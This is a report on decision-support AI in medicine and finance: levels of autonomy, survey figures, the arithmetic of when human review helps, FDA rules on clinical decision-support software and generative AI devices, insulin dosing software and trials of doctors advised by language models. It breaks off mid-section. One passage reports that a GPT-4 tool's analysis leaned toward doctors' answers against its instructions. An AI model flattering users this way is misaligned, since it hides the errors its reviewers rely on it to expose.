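# Decision-support AI in medicine and finance: why humans kept the final decision, and what safety requires without them

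## What advisory AI is and why it came first

Decision-support AI is software that analyses a case, such as a scan or a loan application, and gives a recommendation to a person, who makes the decision. Most of the AI in medicine and finance, and much of it in public administration, has worked this way. A smaller group of systems sends its output straight to the patient, borrower or benefit claimant, without anyone looking at the individual case first.

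A doctor or loan officer who makes the final decision with advice from AI does more than accept or reject its output. They may notice that the output is wrong, may know something about the case that the software lacks, and have to answer for the result. Anyone who removes that person needs to find out which of these jobs the person was actually doing and arrange for something else to do them.

### Advisory, semi-autonomous and autonomous systems

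In an advisory system, the AI recommends and a person makes each final decision. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, an article on European data protection law, gives the example of a tool that classifies a photograph of a skin lesion as benign or malignant. The doctor looks at the photograph and the classification, then makes the diagnosis. In finance, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*.

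A semi-autonomous system makes some decisions on its own but passes critical or ambiguous ones to a person, which engineers call escalation. For example, a diagnostic system might decide some cases itself and ask a clinician for input on others. A payment agent might make small transfers on its own but hold large ones until a person approves them.

In an autonomous system, the output takes effect without a person reviewing that case. The standard medical example is IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018. It analyses photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that no physician reviews the images at the point of care. Another example is the "artificial pancreas" in *Developing medical devices with emerging technologies*, in which a sensor measures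 glucose continuously and an algorithm controls the insulin pump. A lender's model is also autonomous if it approves or declines an online application that no employee reads. People may still set the limits of such a system and audit a sample of its decisions afterwards.

These categories are parts of a longer scale. Engineers began defining levels of automation for remote-controlled machines and aircraft decades before today's AI. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces that history and finds that one level usually differs from the next in whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the human contribution, and in what happens if the human does nothing. A machine that waits for an instruction to act is different from one that acts unless someone stops it, even if the same person oversees both.

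Mills (2026) sets out a five-level scale for finance in *The Mills Review*, a report to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. Mills names each level after the human's role. An operator has the AI summarise a product's terms. A collaborator works with the AI to compare savings products. A consultant gives preferences while the AI builds a plan for switching accounts. An approver signs off a transfer that the AI has prepared, and an observer reads the log of what the AI has already done. The first three levels are advisory. The approver's level is advisory if the person signs off every step, and semi-autonomous if they sign off only the key ones. US medical billing classifies AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous by the work the machine does for the physician. According to *Developing current procedural terminology codes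 that describe the work performed by machines*, an assistive service leaves analysis and interpretation to be done and does not reduce the physician's work.

In safety engineering, safety assurance is the planned work that gives justified confidence that a system's risk is acceptable, such as testing before release and monitoring during use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators use the term "intended use" for the task, users, population and setting for which they approve a system or a developer validates it. The intended use therefore includes the person who consults the system. For example, a safety case for a skin-lesion classifier that a dermatologist consults can rest partly on the claim that the dermatologist will notice when the classifier is wrong. If the same software were used without a dermatologist,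 it would need a new safety case because that claim would no longer apply.

The claim about the dermatologist has a well-known weakness: automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, discuss it alongside two habits that already cause many diagnostic errors, sticking to a first impression and settling on a conclusion before looking at all the evidence. When software presents a finished answer at the start, that answer becomes the doctor's first impression.

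### How common the advisory pattern has been

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms by the Bank and the FCA. The firms reported that 55% of their AI use cases had some degree of automated decision-making and the other 45% had none. Decision-making was fully autonomous in 2% of all use cases. The report also gives a figure of 24% for semi-autonomous systems, but its base is unclear. The wording is "24% of those", which would make it 24% of the 55%, or about 13% of all use cases. However, the 2% in the next line is a share of all use cases, so the 24% may be too.

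The next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. By then the interest had moved to agents, i.e. AI systems that can take actions through other software. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions:

| What the firm's AI agents do | Share of firms |
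|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy (a person must approve certain actions) | 22% |
| Start and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. Full autonomy was rare in both editions of the survey, at 2% of use cases in 2024 and 2% of firms in 2026. These figures don't show whether autonomy increased, because they measure different things and the regulators caution that the survey's respondents and scope changed. Mills thinks many firms could move significantly further along the scale by 2030, although he expects few parts of finance to become entirely autonomous.

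*The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) reviewed the public summaries of 104 AI products for interpreting medical images that the US FDA cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Of these, 59% were triage software, which flags suspicious scans so that a clinician reads them sooner, and another 19% marked possible lesions for the clinician to judge. AI interpreted images without a clinician in only one application, for which the paper cites a trial of diabetic eye screening.

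*Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) covers another set of 104 FDA devices, from May 2021 to April 2023, and classes 52% as assistive, 27% as giving "autonomous information" and 21% as making an "autonomous decision". These figures look very different from the first count, probably because the definitions differ. Triage software reorders a radiologist's queue without anyone's approval, which could be called an autonomous decision, but the radiologist still reads every scan. Such a device is advisory under the definition above, which counts a device as autonomous only if its output takes effect on the case without human review. The number of devices has also grown a great deal since. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 US authorisations up to June 2026, with 335 in 2025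 alone. He does not sort them by autonomy, but only ten came through the FDA's panel for eye devices, so autonomous eye screening can only be a very small share of the total.

### Why developers kept a person in the decision

The usual reason for leaving the final decision to a person is that a person can catch the machine's errors. This works when the person and the machine tend to fail on different cases, and when the person has the time, information and standing to disagree. Mills calls human oversight important but "not a simple safeguard", because it weakens when reviewers have too many cases, see too little of the evidence or rely too readily on the output. A later section covers trials that measured how often doctors catch wrong recommendations.

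People also supply facts that the system lacks. Sokol and colleagues describe two patients, one recovering and one getting worse, whose readings are identical at one moment. A model that treats each moment as a separate data point gives both the same prediction, although one is ready to go home and the other will soon need critical care. A doctor who saw them the day before can tell them apart. The problem is acute in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where how a patient's condition is changing matters more than how severe it is at any one moment. Sokol and colleagues add that AI's successes in medical imaging, including in diabetic retinopathy, involve self-contained tasks whose wider context can often be ignored. That may be part of why autonomous diagnosis started with the eye, where a photograph contains nearly everything relevant and a doctor has less to add.

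Advice also needs less proof before release. Some software that advises clinicians falls outside US device regulation. Triage software is regulated, but because a clinician will interpret every scan anyway, its output is little more than a flag, and the core study that the FDA requires tests the software by itself. IDx-DR, an autonomous system for diabetic eye screening, went through a pivotal trial with 900 patients. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* notes that other systems did not follow its success as quickly as one might have expected, and that building and validating an autonomous system takes substantial effort and risk. The lighter requirement for advice is sensible if clinicians catch the software's errors, but if they don't, needed evidence is missing because the developer never had to collect it.

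The law also favours advisory AI. Licensing rules reserve acts such as prescribing for qualified people, so a developer who cannot change those rules sells to the person with the licence. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, and that rule does not apply when a human takes a real part in the decision. Wilson and colleagues worry that the human's part may be only nominal. They point to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, now withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role and so gave companies an incentive to claim a "human in the loop" without giving further detail.

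Leaving the decision to a doctor also makes it clear who is responsible for accepting a bad recommendation, because the doctor is a named professional with a licence and an insurer. Without the doctor, somebody else has to take on the liability. For IDx-DR, the manufacturer does so by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as an exceptional arrangement. Finance also assigns responsibility to named people, though less strictly. In the 2024 survey, 84% of firms using AI had an accountable person for their AI framework, but most also split accountability among three or more people or bodies. Wilson and colleagues quote Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, who argues that policies requiring human oversight let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. On this view, reviewers take the blame for errors they had little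 chance of preventing.

Users also accept advice more readily than replacement. *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks* (Ingham, 2026) reports a UK poll in which few of those willing to delegate would let an AI assistant move their savings or trade investments. Consumer research for the FCA likewise found that concern increases as AI takes more control. However, Mills reports that one in five UK adults are open to AI making decisions for them, and that demand is strongest where choices feel complex or high-stakes, as with debt and pensions. Even when AI only advises, clinicians often ignore tools that take too long or interrupt their work, and Sokol and colleagues complain that much so-called decision support gives doctors a ready-made conclusion that competes with their own judgement.

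Only two of the reasons for keeping a human reviewer are directly about safety, namely that the reviewer can catch errors and may know facts the system lacks. The lighter burden of proof, liability and easier sales are about cost and blame, and would favour keeping a reviewer even if that person never changed an output. Licensing rules are partly about safety, because legislators wrote them largely to protect patients, but developers must also meet them to do business. The presence of a human reviewer is therefore weak evidence that a system needs one for safety, or that the reviewer makes it safer.

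### When a human check reduces error

Three rates determine whether the person makes decisions more accurate. The AI's error rate, e, is the share of cases in which its output is wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong outputs after which the person still decides correctly. The wrongful override rate, w, is the share of correct outputs after which the person decides wrongly.

If the output takes effect unchanged, the error rate is e. This is the system's standalone performance. With a person deciding, errors arrive by two routes. The AI is wrong and the person fails to correct it, which happens in e(1 − c) of all cases, or the AI is right and the person spoils the answer, which happens in (1 − e)w. Advised performance is the sum:

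advised error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Subtracting this from e leaves ec − (1 − e)w. The person reduces error only when ec is greater than (1 − e)w, meaning they correct more answers than they spoil. This is equivalent to e > w/(c + w). If all errors are equally serious, the check does harm when e falls below this threshold.

Take an invented reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs. The threshold is 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%. Per 1,000 cases:

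| AI error rate | Errors without the person | Errors with the person |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 116 |
| 10% | 100 | 68 |
| 5% | 50 | 44 |
| 2% | 20 | 30 |
| 1% | 10 | 25 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but as the AI improves, there are fewer errors left to catch and more correct answers to change to wrong ones. Somewhere between the third and fourth rows, the check starts to do more harm than good. Wilson and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, which fits this pattern. Human-AI combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. Combining them lowered performance when the AI outperformed the humans and raised it when the AI did not.

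A reviewer who accepts every output has c = 0 and w = 0, so the advised error rate is e. This is complete automation bias, and it adds the expense of a salary without changing accuracy. A reviewer who ignores the AI and errs on a share h of all cases, regardless of its output, has c = 1 − h and w = h. The advised error rate is then h, so the reviewer helps only if he or she is more accurate than the AI. Real reviewers fall between these extremes, and testing the software alone, as is done for triage devices, measures e but not c or w. The values of c and w also change. As a system improves, its remaining errors may be harder to spot, and a reviewer who has seen two hundred correct outputs in a row may look less closely at the next.

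However, errors seldom do equal harm. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that the AI misses 5 of them and raises 95 false alarms. A doctor who reviews every case finds one of the missed patients but wrongly dismisses three whom the AI had identified. The doctor also cancels 60 false alarms and adds 10 new ones. Total errors fall from 100 to 52, with 50 fewer false alarms but two more missed patients. If a missed case does more than 25 times the harm of a false alarm, the review leaves these patients worse off overall.

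The general method is to do the calculation separately for each kind of error, multiply each result by the loss that error causes, and subtract the wages and delay that review involves. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor prevents a net loss equal to 30 false alarms (50 − 20) over 1,000 reviews. Review is then worthwhile only if the wages and delay for each case amount to less than 3% of the loss from a false alarm. A day's wait for a second opinion may do no harm to a patient with a slow-growing lesion but great harm to one with sepsis.

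By the same calculation, a semi-autonomous system should escalate a case to a person only if it belongs to a group in which e is high enough, or errors harmful enough, to justify review. Mills expects retail finance to settle on something like this, with more automation for tasks that are routine and easy to reverse, and stronger controls where an action is high-value or matters to the customer's outcome. Reversibility matters because it limits the harm from an error, as when a bank can undo a mistaken transfer within hours.

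The formula doesn't account for whether errors are scattered or happen all at once. The 2026 survey found that three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, and 凤凰网 notes that one faulty software update could affect many institutions at once. An average error rate of 2% may mean a few scattered mistakes every day or one disastrous week a year. A person who reads every case might notice a sudden run of strange outputs and stop the system, but a catch rate measured case by case doesn't include that benefit.

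## How US medical device rules separate advice from action

In December 2016 the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some clinical decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Developers can sell this software without asking the FDA first. To be excluded, the software must advise a health professional who can check the advice, so software that acts alone does not qualify. Developers of excluded software need to provide less evidence under the Act because the human reviewer serves as a safeguard.

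### The four criteria

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the exemption. A software function has to meet all four criteria:

1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
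3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, the intention being that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

The first two criteria concern the software's input data. The FDA (2026) counts a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, but regards the repeated readings of a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern is a device. Software that works from a radiologist's written report can meet these criteria, while software that analyses the scan itself cannot. The FDA's webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) gives the example of software that examines a smartphone photograph of a mole to judge whether it is malignant. Such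 software fails the first criterion, so a skin-lesion classifier is a device even if a dermatologist makes every diagnosis. This helps to explain why so many of the AI devices the FDA has authorised are advisory.

The third criterion requires the user to be a health professional. Software that makes recommendations to patients or carers is a device, whatever data it uses. If a developer sends an exempt product's output straight to patients, the product comes under FDA regulation even if its code is unchanged.

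The fourth criterion is about whether clinicians can review the basis of the software's advice. The FDA recommends that developers state the intended use, users and patients, and identify the inputs the software needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of any clinical studies. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and flag anything missing or corrupted. Developers may take a different approach if clinicians can still review the basis of the advice.

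In one of the agency's examples, a program that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease passes if it identifies the practice guidelines behind the list, shows how the patient's data match them and indicates what was missing from the record. In another, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails, although its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, because the doctor can't tell what information it used from the record, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which variables drove the recommendation. A program that nobody can follow is therefore a device however accurate it is, and a mediocre one may be exempt if it shows its reasons.

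This criterion gives clinicians an opportunity to catch errors, but developers don't have to measure how many they catch. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". A doctor with patients waiting may still accept whatever the software suggests, even with the guideline on screen. Because the criterion depends on what the developer intends, it isn't clear that a product would lose its exemption if clinicians relied on it heavily in practice.

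### What the exemption saves

In a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), a developer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The FDA (2025) listed the manufacturer's duties after clearance in its letter clearing UpDoc, an insulin program discussed below. The manufacturer must register with the agency every year, control its design and production processes, report adverse events and correct defects. It must also file a new notification before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has approved that kind of change in advance. UpDoc's developer filed on 29 September 2025 and received clearance 85 days later, after spending additional time preparing the evidence before filing.

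A company with an exempt program has none of these duties under device law. For example, a company can immediately start selling software that recommends antibiotics if the software shows a doctor several suitable drugs and the guideline behind them. If the same software sends the prescription to the pharmacy by itself, the company needs FDA authorisation, and the first product of its kind cannot get it by showing equivalence to an earlier device. The FDA does authorise autonomous devices, as it did with an eye test in 2018, but they do not qualify for the exemption.

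The maker of an exempt program doesn't have to report adverse events to the FDA, so years of use by doctors may produce little of the evidence that a later, autonomous version would need. Congress did allow the Secretary of Health and Human Services to return a function to regulation, after notice and a comment period, if the Secretary finds that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

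### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The Act is short, and much depends on how the FDA interprets it. The agency published final guidance in September 2022 and replaced it in January 2026. Neither version is binding, but developers plan their products around the guidance.

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
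| A risk score for a specific disease | Fails criterion 3 | The FDA will leave some scores alone, such as long-term cardiovascular risk |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 |
| Causes of automation bias | Single outputs and urgency | Urgency |

The FDA now applies "enforcement discretion" to software that gives a single recommendation, which means the software is still legally a device but the FDA has chosen not to pursue its maker. Under this policy, a program may recommend one specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA will regulate it. A program may predict a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event, but not the risk over the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS)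 Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's client alert, notes that the FDA doesn't explain how developers should determine that only one option is appropriate.

The FDA still classifies software for urgent decisions as a device, including programs that raise an alarm for sepsis or stroke, but its reason has changed. It now argues that a clinician who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so the software fails the fourth criterion.

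In its 2022 discussion of automation bias, the FDA reasoned that a user who receives a single answer, instead of a list of options, is more likely to accept it without considering other information. This was its main reason for treating single outputs as directives. The 2026 version drops that claim and moves the discussion to a different criterion, but keeps the definition of automation bias and the point about urgency. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the FDA still supports its concern with only one paper, from 2004, on time-critical decision support.

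Critics of the 2022 guidance argued mainly from the text of the Act. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argues that software meets the third criterion if it supports or provides recommendations, and that the Act contains no test for urgency, risk scores or the number of options. According to BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, the lawyer Brad Thompson made the same complaint about urgency and thought the rule restricted doctors as well as developers. Critics also objected on clinical grounds because, as Covington explains, developers seemed to need a list of options even when only one was clinically appropriate. Adding inferior treatments to the list gives the doctor more to read and more chances to make a mistake.

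In *Clinical decision support* (2026), a blog post on the new guidance, DocNotes warns that sophisticated decision logic can now escape oversight if its maker frames it as support, avoids urgent uses and explains it well enough. DocNotes accepts the principle but expects the quality of explanations to vary, and considers automation bias a real problem. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte likewise concludes in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) that companies can sell more products without premarket review.

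The critics' reading of the statute is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether patients are safer. That depends on whether doctors are less likely to catch a wrong recommendation when it comes alone than when it comes in a list. Researchers could test this by showing doctors the same wrong answer both ways. The FDA cited no such experiment when it adopted this claim or when it removed it. Its position on urgency is easier to defend. Treating sepsis alarms as devices requires their makers to produce evidence but doesn't ban the alarms. The makers should have to produce it, because a hurried doctor is a poor check on the software.

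Neither version of the guidance settles how to treat language models. The 2026 text mentions AI only in a list of methods that a developer might describe to users. A developer can describe how it trained a large model, but showing a doctor why the model recommended a particular drug for a particular patient is much harder.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. Generative AI produces open-ended output such as text, and a device built on it may answer the same question differently on different days. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

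The paper places each function on a grid, with one axis for how independently it acts and the other for how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the independence axis: information that doesn't direct anyone, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. A cardiovascular risk score belongs in the first position and a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care in the second. On the harm axis, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

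Information can also rank as high-risk. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, contrasts advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy, which is low on the grid, with advice on whether chest pain needs a hospital visit, which is high. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make it less directive. Since a conversation can begin with general facts and end with an instruction, the FDA would assess whole conversations. It would also count sending everyone to the emergency department as a failure.

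The grid makes finer distinctions than the Cures Act, under which a function is either a device or not. However, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't help developers work out whether their product is a device, or relate the grid to the three existing risk classes for devices. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist, compares the grid's axes to the probability and severity of harm in the international standard for device risk, and says that harm becomes more probable as oversight decreases. That is true only if overseers correct more outputs than they make worse.

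#### Testing a device like a doctor

For evidence before release, the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. No examiner tests a doctor on every possible patient, and no developer can test every possible question to a chatbot. The first stage, called benchmarking, consists of large numbers of tests without patients. Developers would test the finished product as users will meet it, since the foundation model (the general-purpose AI model underneath) may behave differently once they add instructions and safeguards. The ten elements fall into four groups, and a device would need only those relevant to its use and risk:

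| Group | Elements | Examples of what the tests would probe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies and escalating; staying within scope; knowing when to express uncertainty or defer | False reassurance, manipulation by users, false confidence |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge; gathering and analysing information; calculation and measurement; communication | Drug interactions, settling on a diagnosis too early, doses adjusted for kidney function, automation bias |
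| Generalisability | Reliability; performance across groups of patients | Repeated runs, rephrased questions, dialects and accents |
| Agentic competence | Planning and carrying out tasks with several steps | Noticing when a tool has failed, asking a person before an irreversible action |

The second stage is clinical confirmation. The paper gives five forms, in roughly increasing order of rigour and exposure of patients:

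1. In a retrospective evaluation, the developer runs the device on inputs from past patients.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device runs during live care but its outputs are hidden from the people giving that care.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
5. In a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial, researchers follow patients whose care involves the device.

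The FDA doesn't expect every device to need a prospective study, which is reasonable for low-risk functions. But the cheaper alternatives, retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment, don't measure how often a supervisor catches the device's errors, because nobody acts on the output. A safety case that depends on the supervisor therefore needs a simulation or a prospective study in which clinicians use the device.

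Many medical questions have no single correct answer, and for these the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a qualified panel or with a median clinician. The choice matters because half of all clinicians do at least as well as the median one. Graders should be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, and so should any language model used as a grader. Lenz raises the more basic problem that a pass mark should follow from what the developer designed the device to do, but the paper doesn't explain how to specify that for a product whose outputs vary.

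#### Less proof before release, more monitoring after it

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device if its maker monitors it closely after release. The maker could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watch for drift. Drift is a particular danger when another company supplies the foundation model, because that company may update it without involving the device maker.

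Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a device in one population, months before launch, and that the study's cost can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Monitoring also finds failures that nobody predicted. The firm has a commercial interest in this and had proposed such a trade at an FDA committee meeting in 2024. But its argument about changing models is sound, because a trial of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

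Lenz is more sceptical. The FDA offered a similar trade in earlier guidance on weighing the benefits and risks of devices, but in her experience it has been reluctant to follow through. She adds that the FDA may need new legal powers to impose the monitoring requirements. Current quality rules require fresh verification when a design is changed, but a generative device may drift without anyone deciding to change it.

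Sampling also works poorly for rare errors. Suppose a device makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 50 of them (0.5%) seriously wrong. Clinicians who review 2% of its decisions will see one of those errors a month on average, or two if the error rate doubles. If the company investigates whenever reviewers find three or more in a month, it will miss the doubling in about two months out of three. It will also investigate in about one month in twelve when the error rate has not changed. Reviewing more cases or choosing the riskiest ones helps, but both add to the cost that the trade was supposed to save. Even perfect monitoring finds a harmful decision only after it has affected the patient.

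The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. Innolitics, which planned to file a comment, had urged companies answering only one question to choose the one about this trade. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years after that.

### Insulin dosing from information to autonomy

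People with diabetes who use insulin need doses that change with their blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, and too much can push it dangerously low within hours. Software can help with dosing at several levels of independence.

At the lowest level, software informs a doctor. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software takes laboratory glucose results and a diagnosis of pre-diabetes, then lists next steps such as more frequent visits or a referral. A program that listed guideline-based options for changing an insulin plan might also be exempt. Its developer would have to make the reasoning reviewable but wouldn't have to submit a trial or an error rate to the agency. If the program analysed readings from a continuous glucose monitor, it would be a device. A calculator that tells patients how much insulin to take with a meal is also a device, because the user isn't a health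 professional and the decision is urgent.

UpDoc, which the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025, is an example of supervised action. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) reports that its maker describes it as the first FDA-cleared platform of its kind to use patient-facing language models. A clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient, an adult with type 2 diabetes, reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or chat. The software then applies the clinician's rule and tells the patient what dose to take. The language model handles the conversation, while the dosing logic is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose.

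The FDA's clearance documents describe several limits on what UpDoc can do. It can't raise or lower a dose by more than 20% at a time unless the clinician specifies otherwise. Repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Even with the 20% cap, repeated increases can add up to a large change. If the clinician allowed increases every three days, five increases of 20% would take a dose from 20 units to about 50 in 15 days, so the maximum dose that the clinician sets is a more important protection than the cap.

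UpDoc is semi-autonomous because the clinician supervises the dosing rule but doesn't approve each dose. Its developer showed that it was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an earlier insulin program, and submitted tests of its software, cybersecurity and usability, but did no clinical testing. This approach makes sense if the clinician's rule is sound and the software only has to apply it correctly. The conversation introduces a new risk. If the model recorded a dangerously low spoken glucose reading of 58 as 158, which is high, the rule might raise the dose when it should cut it. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc gives no figure for how often the model makes such mistakes, but it requires that any later changes to the product keep the dosing logic deterministic.

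The artificial pancreas automates insulin delivery, but a fully autonomous version of this software would also choose the insulin, set the first dose and revise the plan when it stopped working. Software tests would no longer be enough, because there would be no clinician's rule to compare the output with. The FDA hasn't specified the evidence for each position on its grid, but the discussion paper suggests what the developer might need. Benchmarks would cover dose calculations, implausible readings and the recognition of emergencies. A shadow deployment could then compare the software's plans with doctors' plans, and a prospective study would test whether patients who followed the software's plans had good glucose control without more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. State licensing law would be a separate obstacle, although Utah has granted a waiver for AI prescription renewals.

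The prospective study would have to be large. If no patient in a study of n people suffers a particular harm, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one patient in 1,000 has severe low blood sugar during the study period, the developer would need about 3,000 patients with no cases. Companies would understandably rather do part of this work after release. That might be acceptable for software that recommends skin creams, because a bad recommendation usually does little harm before someone notices. But a wrong insulin dose can put a patient in hospital the same night, so most of the evidence for autonomous dosing should come before release.

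## Doctors advised by language models: does the human check help?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now advise many doctors on diagnosis and treatment. US device rules often rely on doctors to catch a model's mistakes without requiring anyone to measure how often they do, but researchers have begun to measure it. Doctors generally do better with a model's advice than without it, but the advised doctors did not clearly beat the model in any of the four studies below that also scored it alone.

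### Early trials and better-designed tools

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found the same pattern in human-AI teams generally. The 106 experiments they pooled were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few can have used modern language models. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on the language people use about AI, reports that the teams on average did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, but 0.64 better than humans alone. On those averages, a hospital would gain by giving AI to doctors who had none, but might gain more by finding out whether the doctor or the AI is more accurate and using only that one.

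A 2024 trial found that doctors benefited little from GPT-4's advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some doctors GPT-4 alongside their usual reference tools and others the usual tools only. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it, so the doctors who did have it gained almost nothing from a system that was better at diagnosing these cases.

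One possible reason was that the doctors had little practice in questioning a chatbot. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025; published in a journal in 2026) reports a trial of a design meant to solve this. A version of GPT-4 formed its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's, and summarised where the two agreed and disagreed. The trial had 70 doctors. Those who saw the AI's opinion before answering scored 85% on average. The others scored 75% on their own and 82% after reading the AI's opinion. The AI alone scored 87% in the main results, though the abstract gives 90%. The gap between the AI and the advised doctors was not statistically significant, but the comparison used only 30 AI answers and could have missed a modest difference.

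Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first also did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. An AI answer that becomes the doctor's first impression helps if it is usually right, though critics of decision support worry about this effect. The transcripts suggested that the model's analysis also leaned towards the doctor's answers, even though it was instructed to analyse the case before considering them, which would make it less likely to expose the doctor's errors.

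Later evidence on doctors advised by language models is mostly positive. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses from 2026 in which doctors with language models outperformed doctors alone on average, although the gain varied with the model, the cases and the study design.

### How often a model's advice could cause serious harm

These trials mostly scored diagnosis, but a correct diagnosis can still come with a dangerous plan. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; updated in 2026 with newer models and a trial) measured whether following a model's advice could hurt the patient. The researchers selected 100 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. They took ten cases from each of ten specialties and changed details such as exact ages and laboratory values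 so that nobody could identify the patients.

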